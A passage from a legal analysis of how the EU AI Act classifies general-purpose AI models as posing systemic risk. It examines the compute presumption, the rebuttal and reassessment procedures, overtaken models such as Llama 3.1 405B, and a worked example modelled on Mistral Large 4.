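The notification result may look surprising because it depends on when Chapter V started to apply, not on anything about the model. The duty to notify began on 2 August 2025, ten months after this model's release and some months after others had overtaken it. Had the duty existed in 2024, the provider would have notified before training, the model would have counted as one of the best, and the answer would have been yes. The start date affects the result only for older models, because the provider of a new model has two weeks to notify and cannot wait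 for competitors to improve.

On the every-moment reading, the model met the condition only from October 2024 until the following spring, before any of the duties applied.

A "no" in the table does not by itself release the provider from its obligations, because the model is above 10^25 FLOP and is therefore presumed to have high-impact capabilities whichever date is right. Whether a provider can rebut that presumption years after release is a separate question. The news service MLex reported in 2026 that the threshold reflected technology from two and a half years earlier, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite calls from experts and governments. Until the threshold changes, the presumption applies roughly the standard of late 2023 to every new model, even though the Commission has rejected a fixed standard for the definition of high-impact capabilities.

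### Arguments for a fixed or a moving standard

The best argument for a fixed standard comes from critics who think the Act has a moving one. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) describe a "moving target problem", in which new releases cause earlier frontier models to lose their classification even though their risks and uses have not changed. A model that could help a criminal in 2024 can give the same help in 2026. They also point out that models well short of the frontier, such as the image models people use to make sexualised fakes of real women and children, do serious harm.

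As an interpretation of the current law, this argument conflicts with Article 3(65), which requires a systemic risk to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues consider three meanings of that phrase and conclude, with some regret, that the risk has to be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others, so a danger that old and new models share to about the same degree does not qualify, however grave it is. They therefore want legislators to amend the Act to define systemic risk independently of the frontier and state separately which models trigger the Article 55 duties. Legislators could select those models by compute, benchmark results, company size or release after a specified date.

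The law firm DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes "the most advanced models" as a standard that is deliberately broad because it is expected to evolve, and that gives the Commission wide discretion.

The main reason to let the comparison change as newer models appear is that people understand the dangers of the newest models least. Society has had time to find out what an older model can do and to prepare for it. An overtaken model may also add little danger, since anyone with bad intentions could use a better one. This second argument is weaker when the older model's weights are public, because a criminal may well prefer it to a newer model that a company runs on its own servers and can monitor and restrict. The disagreement is largely about whether the law should count all the harm a model can do or only what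 it adds to the harm other models already make possible.

A moving standard could be updated at intervals. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests a revision every six months. Its method uses a weighted sum to combine a model's results on several benchmarks into one score. The regulator picks a reference model, and that model's score becomes the minimum for high-impact capabilities. The paper's worked example uses GPT-4o, which sets the minimum at 0.99. When the regulator moves to a stronger reference model, the minimum rises, and the paper states that some models may then no longer count as having high-impact capabilities. The study was external advice for the Commission's Joint Research Centre and does not represent the Commission's view.

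Fixed revision dates would remove much of the uncertainty in the every-moment reading, because a provider would know when its model's position might change. However, old models would need new tests, since Hobbhahn and colleagues would also retire any benchmark on which the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum. These tests should be affordable, because Hobbhahn and colleagues would generally avoid any benchmark that costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. That is far less than the cost of meeting the Article 55 duties for another six months.

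## A new model above the line but behind the leaders

A new model that crosses 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 may already be well behind the leaders when it is released. The Act still presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, so the provider has to notify the Commission and comply with Article 55 unless the Commission grants an exception. Article 52 contains the procedure for exceptions, and the Commission's guidelines supply most of the detail.

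### Two possible arguments

Under Article 52(2), in the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". Read literally, the paragraph applies to a model that "meets the condition referred to in Article 51(1), point (a)", meaning that it has high-impact capabilities, and lets the provider argue that the model still presents no systemic risks. This fits a mediocre model awkwardly, because its provider wants to argue that the model never met the condition.

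In paragraph 34 of its guidelines, the European Commission reasons that a model without high-impact capabilities cannot present systemic risk, because systemic risk is by definition specific to those capabilities. A provider can therefore avoid systemic-risk classification by showing either that its model lacks high-impact capabilities or that it has them but still presents no systemic risk. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reads the guidelines the same way.

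The second ground is narrow because paragraph 40 rules out any argument that relies on existing or planned safety mitigations. The Commission reasons that a model with mitigations still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can count towards the provider's Article 55 duties, but it cannot remove the model from the class. The guidelines give no example of an argument that would succeed on this ground, and a provider behind the frontier will nearly always do better with the first one.

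(These paragraph numbers are from the July 2025 text. The version that the European Commission formally adopted that November has the same rules, with most numbers one lower.)

### From notification to decision

The provider must file its arguments with its notification. Both go to the AI Office through EU SEND, a platform for confidential documents, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Because the two-week deadline usually starts when the provider plans the training run, it must prepare its case before the model exists. Article 52(2) has no separate provision for arguments the provider thinks of later, or for a model that turns out worse than expected.

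Paragraph 35 of the guidelines therefore accepts forecasts as well as actual benchmark results, and mentions "scaling analyses" as a basis for them. In a scaling analysis, a developer trains several small models with the planned method, plots their results against training compute, and extends the curve to the size of the full run. The European Commission also "strongly" advises providers to add anything else that affects capability:

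- the architecture, the number of parameters and the number of training examples
- the methods for selecting and processing data, and for training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- the expected use of tools and the expected context length (how much material the model can handle at once).

The provider has the burden of producing this evidence, so the Commission does not have to prove that a model above the line is one of the best. The Commission could probably check the provider's claims, since the powers it gained in August 2026 include access to models for evaluation (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The guidelines describe the procedure more fully than the Commission's earlier working paper did, according to a comparison by the law firm Orrick (*EU Commission*, 2025).

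The Commission then decides whether to accept the arguments. Before rejecting them, it must send the provider a draft decision and let the provider respond. The provider may also see the Commission's file, except for other companies' confidential information. These rights come from Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission must give reasons for its final decision either way, and if it rejects the arguments, the provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision.

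Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for the decision. A model near the frontier can lose most of its commercial value within a year, so an acceptance that takes nine months is worth very little.

### The "manifestly" test

Under Article 52(3), the Commission must reject a provider's arguments if they are "not sufficiently substantiated" and the provider has failed to demonstrate that its model poses no systemic risk. Under paragraph 37 of the guidelines, however, when a provider disputes its model's capabilities, the Commission will ask whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, a phrase that also appears in the EU's Digital Markets Act.

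Under this version, a provider only has to cast doubt on the presumption, which is easier than disproving it, but the doubt has to be obvious. Simple evidence, such as a wide gap on several well-known benchmarks, will probably work better than a long technical argument about a close result. The word "manifestly" does not appear in Article 52, so a provider that lost only because of that word could argue in court that the guidelines cannot make the Act's test stricter.

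Under paragraph 39, how far a model exceeds the compute threshold matters, as well as its benchmark scores. A provider at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has an easier case than one at 9 × 10^25, even if their forecasts are identical. This makes sense before training, when the planned compute is much more certain than any forecast of the model's performance. Once outsiders can test the finished model, the size of the excess adds little to the test results.

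### Duties in the meantime, and after acceptance

Filing arguments does not suspend any duties. Under paragraph 41, if the Commission rejects the arguments, the provider has owed the Article 55 duties since the model met the condition. A provider that stopped work on those duties while waiting for the decision would have been in breach for that whole period.

If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end only when it informs the provider. Even a provider that was right from the start must evaluate and secure its model until then. This is hard to reconcile with Article 51(1), because a model that never had high-impact capabilities never met the condition for entering the class. The Commission in effect treats the presumption as enough to impose the duties until a decision removes them.

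After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the Commission relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission may then turn the acceptance into a rejection. Further training by the provider could be a reason for this, but progress by competitors could hardly be one, since it only makes the model look weaker.

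The Commission can still designate the model later under the Annex XIII criteria. A model with unremarkable benchmark results might therefore leave the class and later return through designation if it gains a very large number of users.

### A model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP

Mistral Large 4, from the French developer Mistral, is a good basis for an example, because it is a new European model whose training compute is probably close to the line. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, and Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’*, puts the training time at roughly two months. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. If u is the share of that speed that Mistral achieved, the total is

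3,800 × 5.2 × 10^6 seconds × 2.5 × 10^15 × u ≈ 4.9 × 10^25 × u

For a typical u of 20 to 40 per cent, this gives 1 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A lower-precision format would allow more. But the true figure could also be lower. The model uses 49 billion parameters for each token, so by the 6 × P × D rule it would need 34 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than twice as many as DeepSeek-V3 used. Mistral does not appear to have published a total, and Large 4 could be on either side of the line.

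Suppose another European developer notifies the Commission in December 2026 of a planned training run of 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP and forecasts that the model will perform about as well as Mistral Large 4.

#### The provider's case

The provider would start with general capability. Maier (2026) reports in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that the released version of Large 4 scores 26 on the current Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, tenth of the 23 models compared. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 on nearly the same version of the index, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), a machine-written summary of a French news report. The legal standard is to "match or exceed" the most advanced models, and Large 4 falls well short of it with less than half the score of one of them.

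Large 4 is not among the best open-weight models either. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, places it behind models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

The provider would add that its training compute is only twice the threshold and 4 per cent of the compute usually estimated for Grok 4, which is already 17 months old. Under paragraph 39, both facts make compute a weak indication that the model is among the most advanced.

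#### The Commission's case

Cybersecurity is the provider's main difficulty. Large 4 ranks among the top five models on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, and Mistral reports that it scored 82 per cent, "the highest of any model", on a test of reproducing and then patching a real software vulnerability. Article 3(64) does not specify whether a model must match the leaders overall or whether matching them in one dangerous ability is enough. Since public security is one of the interests Article 3(65) protects, the Commission could reasonably focus on the ability that threatens it most.

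The 82 per cent is partly a measure of refusal policy, in Maier's view, because Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra score near zero on the same test by refusing to do the task. The provider could argue that the leaders' real ability is higher than their scores and that its own model is still behind. The Commission could reply that the definition concerns capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models, and that a criminal would choose a model that does the work. The provider could not cite its safety training in response. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests across three tests, but paragraph 40 excludes mitigations, and anyone with the weights can remove them by further training.

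The Commission could also question the choice of index. On the previous version, Large 4 scored 38 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, a gap of 20 points. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis changed the index so that 60 per cent of its tests were private or had secret answers, and the gap grew to 33 points although neither model had changed. Le Fil IA reports that twelve models with published or promised weights lost 12 to 16 points. The new version is probably the better measure because secret tests are harder to train for, but a provider that cited only the new version, with its larger gap, would invite questions, even though a 20-point gap is also large.

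Forecasts based on early results can also miss gains from later training. Between the preview and the release of Large 4, about three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of working in a computer's command line, from 28.3 to 41 per cent. Its score on the general index barely moved, which shows how difficult it may be to identify a "substantial change" after an acceptance.

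Finally, the Commission would read the provider's advertising. The announcement of Large 4 has a section headed "Frontier performance" and calls the model one of the world's strongest for cybersecurity. These October claims would make it awkward for the provider to argue to the AI Office in December that the model is not among the most advanced.

The provider clearly has the better case on general capability, and it should probably win if the Commission compares models as a whole. If the Commission thinks one dangerous ability is enough for systemic risk, a reasoned rejection based on cybersecurity would be defensible. Neither the Act nor the guidelines settle which approach is right, and the outcome for models like this one may depend on which approach the Commission takes.

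### Why the argument gets stronger

When GPT-4 appeared in 2023, a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP was the largest in the world, and its developer could not have claimed to be behind. A simple calculation gives an idea of how much that has changed. Suppose that all developers have equally good methods, so that a new model falls short only because of its smaller training run. With the largest run growing 4.5-fold a year and efficiency sixfold, the leader gains the equivalent of a 27-fold increase in compute each year. If F is the largest run and C is the new model's training compute, the new model is behind by

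ln(F / C) / ln 27 years

| Largest run (FLOP) | Multiple of 2 × 10^25 | How far behind a new model at 2 × 10^25 is |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 (estimate for GPT-4, March 2023) | 1 | not behind |
| 5 × 10^26 (estimate for Grok 4, July 2025) | 25 | 12 months |
| 4 × 10^27 (historical trend, December 2026) | 200 | 19 months |
| 8 × 10^28 (historical trend, December 2028) | about 4,000 | 30 months |

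The last two rows are probably too high. If the best models of late 2026 used only about 10^26 FLOP, which is consistent with Kaplan's disclosure, the difference in compute would put a new model at 2 × 10^25 just six months behind. Any further gap would have to come from poorer data or methods. The provider's argument would still become stronger over time if the leaders kept their best methods secret. If those methods spread quickly, a developer with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might build a model near the frontier and would then have no good claim to an exception.

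A provider could also avoid the procedure by waiting about five months. Better methods would then let it train an equally capable model with just under 10^25 FLOP, and no presumption would apply. This makes a strict approach to models slightly above the line harder to defend, because a rejection would impose duties for one model that the provider could avoid by training an equally capable one a few months later.

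### An exception for dozens of models

As the frontier rises, more providers can make the same argument. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably cross the line in the following months. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts put about two thirds of the new models above the line in 2027 and 2028 far behind the leaders in compute. If the providers of all these models can rely on the same ground, it is hard to describe that ground as exceptional.

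The words "due to its specific characteristics" cause a similar problem. They seem to describe something unusual about the model itself, such as a failed training run or data from an unusually narrow field. A provider whose model is simply behind is relying mainly on its competitors' progress. The Commission's duty under Article 51(3) to keep the thresholds up to date supports this narrower reading, because it suggests that legislators expected to deal with general progress by raising the thresholds and to leave rebuttals for unusual cases.

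A reasonable reply is that "exceptionally" may describe the legal structure, in which the presumption is the rule and a rebuttal the exception, without limiting how many providers can succeed. How a model compares with others is also a fact about that model, and the definition of high-impact capabilities makes it the decisive one. Paragraph 34 of the guidelines expressly accepts arguments of this kind. If the line is out of date, the Commission's failure to change it is a poor reason to reject a provider's rebuttal when its model does not meet the Act's condition.

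The second view is more convincing as law, because a presumption should not override the condition it is meant to help identify. However, it would take more work to apply. EU law generally requires the Commission to treat similar cases alike, so accepting the argument for one ordinary model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP would make it hard to reject for similar models, each of which would need its own file and reasoned decision. The Commission may therefore prefer to read "exceptionally" strictly until it changes the threshold.

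### No publicly known rebuttal

As of early December 2026, no provider, including Mistral and other European developers, is publicly known to have filed a rebuttal, and no Commission ruling on one is publicly known. Such cases may well exist, because Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its decisions. A model whose provider had won would be missing from the public list of models with systemic risk, but the Commission does not appear to have published that list yet.

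The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes that the AI Office now expects companies to have already checked the criteria for systemic risk. A company that had decided its model was too weak to be classed as posing systemic risk would have to explain why it had not notified the Commission.

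Many providers may have little reason to file for a model's removal from the class. The guidelines allow a company to develop some mitigations once and apply them to all its models, so a developer that already has one model in the class gains less by removing another. The gain is greatest for a company whose only model above the line is well behind the frontier, especially if it publishes the weights and could regain the open-source exemptions. Mistral may not have the incentive of regaining those exemptions for Large 4, even if the model is above the line. Maier notes that the licence requires any company offering the model as a service to obtain a separate commercial licence. That restriction might disqualify the model from the exemptions anyway.

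## An older model that was advanced when it was released

A provider can contest its model's classification when it notifies the Commission, but it has no grounds to do so if the model is one of the best at that point. It may have a strong argument a year or two later, but Article 52 contains no stage at which to make it.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a useful test case because its training compute is public and it was close to the best models of its day. According to Meta's own paper, training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost 50 times as much as the largest Llama 2 model. Calviño (2024) quoted these figures a few days after the release in *The EU AI Act migth prevent Meta from implementing their AI models*, and feared that the Act would keep such a model out of Europe. If the best score on Epoch AI's index keeps rising at its recent pace, Llama's gap to the leader will grow from 46 points in November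 2026 to about 60 in August 2027, when Meta first has to bring the model into full compliance.

### Three years old when the duties take effect

Llama's deadline of 2 August 2027 comes from Article 111(3), the transitional rule for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. The Digital Omnibus did not change this rule, as the marked-up text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows.

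Section 5.3 of the July 2025 guidelines offers some relief to providers of older models. The European Commission promises them support from the AI Office. It also does not require retraining or "unlearning" (removing the influence of particular training data) where this is impossible for past actions, where information about the data is missing, or where retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify such cases in their copyright policy and training-data summary. These provisions all concern what went into the model, and the section has no exemption or procedure for a model that better ones have overtaken.

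Some of the Article 55 duties fit Llama badly. Nobody can steal weights that Meta gives away, so the cybersecurity duty has little left to protect (recital 115 qualifies this duty with "if appropriate"). The European Commission accepted in its early questions and answers that Article 55 measures may be harder to carry out after an open release, and concluded that providers may need to assess and reduce risks before release. But Meta released Llama nine days before the Act entered into force. The remaining duties are mostly evaluation, risk assessment and incident tracking, for a model that other people run on their own machines.

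Meta would also gain less from losing the status than most providers of open models. Its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, and paragraph 83 of the guidelines lists such limits among those that disqualify a licence from the open-source exemptions. Meta would therefore no longer have the Article 55 duties but would keep its documentation duties.

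#### A first notification in 2027

Llama may be able to avoid systemic-risk status in a way that newer models cannot. Notification is one of the obligations in the Act, so the 2027 deadline arguably covers it too. In paragraph 115 of the guidelines, the European Commission expected providers of models still to be released to notify it within two weeks of 2 August 2025, and did not mention models already on the market. If Meta's first notification is due only in 2027, Meta can include arguments against systemic-risk status under Article 52(2), and the Commission will compare Llama with the most advanced models at that time. Meta should need only a few benchmark scores to show that Llama has fallen behind them.

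The other possible reading is that the duty to notify covered every model from August 2025, and that Article 111(3) only gives providers of older models extra time to comply in full. Even on that reading, Llama was already well behind when notification was due, with a score of 128 against 150 for GPT-5. It is not publicly known whether Meta has notified the Commission.

If it has not, Meta should file well before the deadline. The duties continue until the Commission accepts Meta's arguments, and the Commission has no time limit for deciding. If Meta files on the last permitted day, it could spend months evaluating Llama while it waits for a fairly predictable answer.

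Models released since August 2025 do not get this late start. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the cut-off date. It has not published the model's training compute, but the figure is presumably above the threshold, so OpenAI had to notify the Commission while GPT-5 was among the best models in the world. By November 2026, GPT-5 was 24 points behind the leader. The missing procedure is an obstacle for such models, and every frontier release adds another model to the group.

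### The missing exit

Whether a provider can get its model reconsidered depends on how the model entered the class.

| How the model entered the class | Is there a Commission decision? | Later review in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| The provider notified and raised no objection | No | None |
| The provider notified, objected and lost | Yes, a rejection | None |
| The provider failed to notify, and the Commission designated the model under Article 52(1) | Yes, a designation | None |
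| The Commission designated the model under Article 52(4) | Yes, a designation | Reassessment, at the earliest after six months |

The first row is the normal case for a frontier model. The provider reports the model's compute and the Act itself classifies the model, so the Commission makes no decision that it could later revoke or a court could annul.

A provider that objected to its model's status and lost is in a slightly better position than one that accepted the status, because it has a rejection decision. It could have challenged that decision in court, and EU institutions can generally repeal their own decisions for the future when circumstances change. Paragraph 42 of the guidelines lets the Commission turn an acceptance of a provider's objection into a rejection, but no paragraph covers the reverse.

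Article 52(5), in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows reassessment of models designated "pursuant to paragraph 4". It doesn't cover designation for failure to notify, the third row, because that rests on paragraph 1. This exclusion could be a deliberate penalty, but it could equally be loose drafting, since it leaves a provider that broke the rules in 2026 without a review in 2030.

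Legislators may have thought that presumed models needed no procedure of their own because the Commission would raise the compute threshold as technology advanced. A model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would then fall below the threshold, along with others trained with similar compute. The Commission has not raised it, so providers of old models have neither a higher threshold nor an individual procedure to rely on.

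### The case for lapse

The argument for lapse is that Article 51(1) covers a model only if it "has" high-impact capabilities, and Llama no longer has them. But the presumption in Article 51(2) is also in the present tense. It applies when a model's training compute "is greater than" 10^25 FLOP, which will be true of Llama for as long as the model exists. The tense of Article 51(1) can therefore show that a model may stop meeting the actual condition, but not how a provider can overcome the presumption that the model still meets it.

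A better argument is that, under the definition of systemic risk, a model without high-impact capabilities cannot pose systemic risk. The Commission already accepts this argument for new models. Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for the status, because the model must also pose a systemic risk in the full sense of Article 3(65). On their reading, an overtaken model meets neither condition. In their "moving target" criticism, they assume that such a model loses its classification, but they do not explain what happens to the compute presumption.

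If that is right, Llama poses no systemic risks that its provider would have to assess and mitigate. The purpose of the compute threshold suggests the same conclusion. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommended using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and the group cannot stay near that size if models join it but never leave.

The weakness of this argument is that a definition determines which models belong in the class, but not who checks whether a model still does. If the status lapsed automatically, only the provider would check the evidence. That evidence matters because a model can fall behind overall and still lead in one dangerous ability, as Mistral Large 4 may do in cybersecurity. Nobody would claim that for Llama, but it could be plausible for a model that lost the overall lead six months ago.

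Equal treatment is probably the argument a court would take most seriously. EU law forbids treating comparable situations differently without an objective reason. At the sixfold yearly efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, matching Llama in July 2027 will take about

3.8 × 10^25 / 6^3 ≈ 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP

or less than 2 per cent of the line. The provider of that new model would have no Article 55 duties at all. The comparison is even closer with a new model that used exactly as much compute as Llama and turned out exactly as capable. Its provider would have to notify, but could point to the models of 2027 and would almost certainly win. A provider whose equally capable model was at the frontier when it notified could not make the same argument, even though both models would be on the market at the same time and could do the same things.

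Two defences of the current text are not very convincing. The first is that both providers get one opportunity, at the same stage, and the older model did not deserve an exception at that stage. But the duties are about present and future risks, so a model's rank at an earlier date is a weak reason to impose them now. The second is that the older model probably has more users and more products built on it, but the Commission can designate a model separately if its large number of users is the concern. Still, equal treatment only requires that the older model's provider get a chance to prove the same facts, and the status can remain until someone has proved them.

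### The case for persistence

The simplest argument for keeping a model's systemic-risk status is that its training compute never falls. This is also the weakest argument, because compute is only evidence of capability, and providers of new models can already rebut it with better evidence. Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP was strong evidence of advanced capability in July 2024 but is very weak evidence now. Three years of test results are also better evidence of what Llama can do than the size of its training run ever was.

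The lifecycle rule is a stronger argument that an older model keeps its systemic-risk status. In paragraphs 22 to 24 of the guidelines, the European Commission cites recitals 114 and 115, under which providers should take appropriate measures "along the entire model's lifecycle". The Commission interprets the lifecycle broadly, from the start of the first large training run through "development, market availability, and use". Documentation and governance measures, like risk assessment, must cover that whole period. If the duties last for the whole lifecycle and depend on the status, the status seems to last that long too.

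But the recitals are addressed to providers of models *with systemic risk*, so they assume that a model already has that status. Paragraph 23 covers whether an updated Llama is still the same model, not whether that model is still classified as having systemic risk. The Commission's rules also allow the duties to end partway through a model's lifecycle, either when the Commission accepts a provider's arguments, which can happen after release, or if it lifts a designation. Under paragraph 24, risk measures should be "effective, adequate, and proportionate to the systemic risks", which at least implies that providers can do less as the risks shrink.

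Legal certainty also favours keeping the status over letting it lapse automatically. If the status ended as soon as a model stopped matching the best, OpenAI, the Commission and a company building on GPT-5 could each in good faith name a different end date. Hacker and colleagues point out that the term "most advanced" becomes especially vague when progress stalls, because many models are then close to the best. If an incident occurred between the disputed dates, the parties would disagree over whether the provider had to report it.

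Legal certainty is a good reason to require a dated decision before a model loses systemic-risk status, but a poor reason to give providers no way to end that status. It also protects providers, who are entitled to know what the law requires of them. Telling them that a duty ends when the capability ends does not make the law clearer if they have no way to establish that the capability has ended.

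Hacker and colleagues argue against a moving standard because a model's dangers remain when a better one appears. Llama may even be able to do more in 2027 than in 2024, because people keep finding better ways to connect old models to tools and other software. The European Commission's early questions and answers mention this "scaffolding", along with reach, as a reason a model short of the state of the art might still pose systemic risks. If systemic-risk status lapsed automatically, a company could also shed its duties for one model just by releasing a stronger one, although its customers might keep using the old one for years.

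This argument is strong as policy, but the Act as it stands provides for such a model through designation. If an old model is dangerous because millions of people use it, or because new tools have made it much more capable, the Commission can designate it under Article 52(4) and give reasons. The provider could then challenge the decision and request reassessment. Keeping every old model in the class in case some are dangerous would classify them without individual reasons and give their providers fewer rights.

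The better arguments that systemic-risk status lapses when a model is overtaken are mostly compatible with the better arguments that the status persists. Together, they show that an overtaken model should be able to lose the status, but that its provider should not be the only judge of when. A provider that stopped complying would have a respectable legal argument, but it would risk a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

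### Possible exits for a presumed model

#### A late rebuttal

A provider could later send the Commission the arguments it would have sent with its notification if the model had been weaker at the time. The obstacle is that Article 52(2) allows a provider to present such arguments "with its notification".

The phrase sets out when providers may submit arguments as of right, but it does not expressly forbid the Commission from reading later ones. Even if the Commission were willing to read them, its guidelines compare the model with the best models "at the time of notification". If OpenAI submitted a late rebuttal for GPT-5, a literal reading would compare GPT-5 with the models of August 2025, and OpenAI would lose. For the rebuttal to succeed, the Commission would have to relax the deadline and also use a later comparison date.

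#### Reassessment by analogy

The provider could instead ask the Commission to apply Article 52(5) by analogy, as if the Commission had designated the model. The Court of Justice occasionally allows this. In *Krohn* (1985), it accepted that a company may rely on rules written for others if they are very similar to the rules that apply to the company, and if the rules that apply to it have a gap that conflicts with a general principle of EU law.

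There is a serious argument that providers of presumed models should also be able to request reassessment, because presumed and designated models are in the same class and have the same Article 55 duties, and equal treatment is a general principle. The main objection is that legislators may have left presumed models out intentionally. Article 52(5) explicitly names paragraph 4, and courts are reluctant to extend a list that legislators have closed. The benefit would also be modest, because even for a designated model the Commission only "may" decide to reassess.

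The Commission also could not solve the problem by designating the model first and reassessing it later. If it lifted the designation, the presumption based on training compute would still keep the model in the systemic-risk class.

#### A decision on the Commission's own initiative

EU institutions can act only within the powers they have been given, and Articles 51 and 52 do not expressly empower the Commission to remove a presumed model from the class. The Commission's duty to keep the public list up to date suggests that models can be removed, but that is a weak basis for a decision that ends legal duties.

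Changing the guidelines looks more promising. Under paragraph 116, the European Commission will review them when practical experience or technological developments make it necessary. Without new legislation, it could add a paragraph inviting late arguments from providers whose models have been overtaken. A court could still disagree, because guidelines cannot amend the Act. However, the Commission is the only authority that enforces Chapter V, and it could not easily fine a provider for relying on its published procedure.

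The Commission could also take the smaller step of telling a provider by private letter that it does not intend to take enforcement action over an old model. The letter would be useful to the provider, but the model would keep its systemic-risk status, and a later Commission could change its mind after an incident.

#### The EU courts

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets a company ask the General Court to annul a Commission act addressed to it, normally within two months. The provider of a presumed model has received no such act, so it would have to ask the Commission to confirm that the model has left the systemic-risk class and wait for a refusal. The provider could challenge the refusal only if the decision it requested would itself have been open to challenge. That decision should qualify, because ending the Article 55 duties would clearly change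 the provider's legal position. The Commission would probably argue that it had no power to grant the request, and the court would then have to rule on whether the Act lets a model leave the class at all.

If the Commission does not answer, the provider can sue under Article 265 TFEU. It must first formally call on the Commission to act. If the Commission still has not responded after two months, the provider has two more months to sue. The action succeeds only if the Commission had a duty to act, which is doubtful here, and almost any definite reply, including a refusal, ends the case. Article 265 is therefore useful mainly for getting a refusal that the provider can challenge under Article 263.

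The provider could also stop complying and raise the point as a defence if the Commission fined it. The courts have full power to review fines under the Act, and may cancel or reduce them. This would produce a clear ruling, but few companies would risk a fine to get one. All these proceedings are also slow. A case at the General Court typically takes well over a year, and the provider of a closed model may have retired the model by then.

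### Withdrawing the model from the market

Retiring a closed model is the only way a provider can end its systemic-risk status without anyone's permission. Once the provider shuts off access, nobody uses the model, and its lifecycle ends even under the Commission's broad definition. Retirement is attractive for the oldest closed models because, under Article 111(3), a provider that retires one before August 2027 avoids the cost of bringing it into compliance.

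To end its duties for an older model, the provider has to retire the model completely. Under paragraph 53 of the guidelines, a model counts as being on the market if it runs internal processes that are essential to a service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission. A company that closed public access to an old model but kept using it to run one of its own products would therefore keep the duties.

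Withdrawal works much less well for Llama. Meta can remove the weights from its own site and ask other hosts to do the same, but it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded. The Commission's definition of the lifecycle includes "use", which would continue, so Meta might still have to assess the model's risks and track serious incidents after withdrawing it. Meta would then have even less influence over how people used the model.

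The Commission's strongest powers have the same limitation. After incidents involving OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Act defines recall for AI systems as getting them returned, taken out of service or disabled. A company can do that with a model on its own servers, but once the weights have been downloaded, a recall order could do little beyond stopping further official distribution.

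A provider could also exclude the EU from the start. Under paragraph 59 of the guidelines, if a developer clearly bars the use of its model in the EU and another company builds it into a product there, the second company becomes the provider. This rule is aimed at models first supplied outside the EU, so it would not undo the release of Llama 3.1 405B. For later models, it could shift the provider's duties to a much smaller firm, which might be unable to evaluate the model it had downloaded.

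### Modified versions of an old model

Since people will go on adapting Llama whatever Meta does, it matters whether its status passes to the adapted versions. In paragraphs 60 to 71 of the guidelines, the European Commission concludes that it usually does not. The modifying company becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model, and the Commission's rough test, a third of the original training compute, is a high bar for Llama:

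3.8 × 10^25 / 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

By the 6 × P × D rule, this means training all 405 billion parameters on another 5.2 trillion tokens. That is comparable to the computation Mistral probably used for all of Large 4, and a company with those resources would get a far better model by starting over with current methods. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test for now.

Because the threshold for modifications is relative to the original model's training compute, a company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify Llama without becoming a provider, although a new model trained with that much compute would be above the 10^25 line on its own. If the modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. By publishing its figure, Meta allowed companies to use almost four times as much compute to modify Llama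 as they could have if the figure were secret and impossible to estimate.

The one-third threshold may also be too high. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found that fine-tuning improves a language model's performance by a statistically significant 2 per cent or so once it reaches 14.4 per cent of the original compute. They proposed that the United States count fine-tuning towards the reporting threshold in an executive order, since revoked, whenever it exceeded 15 per cent of the original compute. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because theirs determines which compute to count, while the European one determines who is responsible for the resulting model. But the finding suggests that a modification can matter well before it reaches a third of the original compute. For Llama, 15 per cent would be 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

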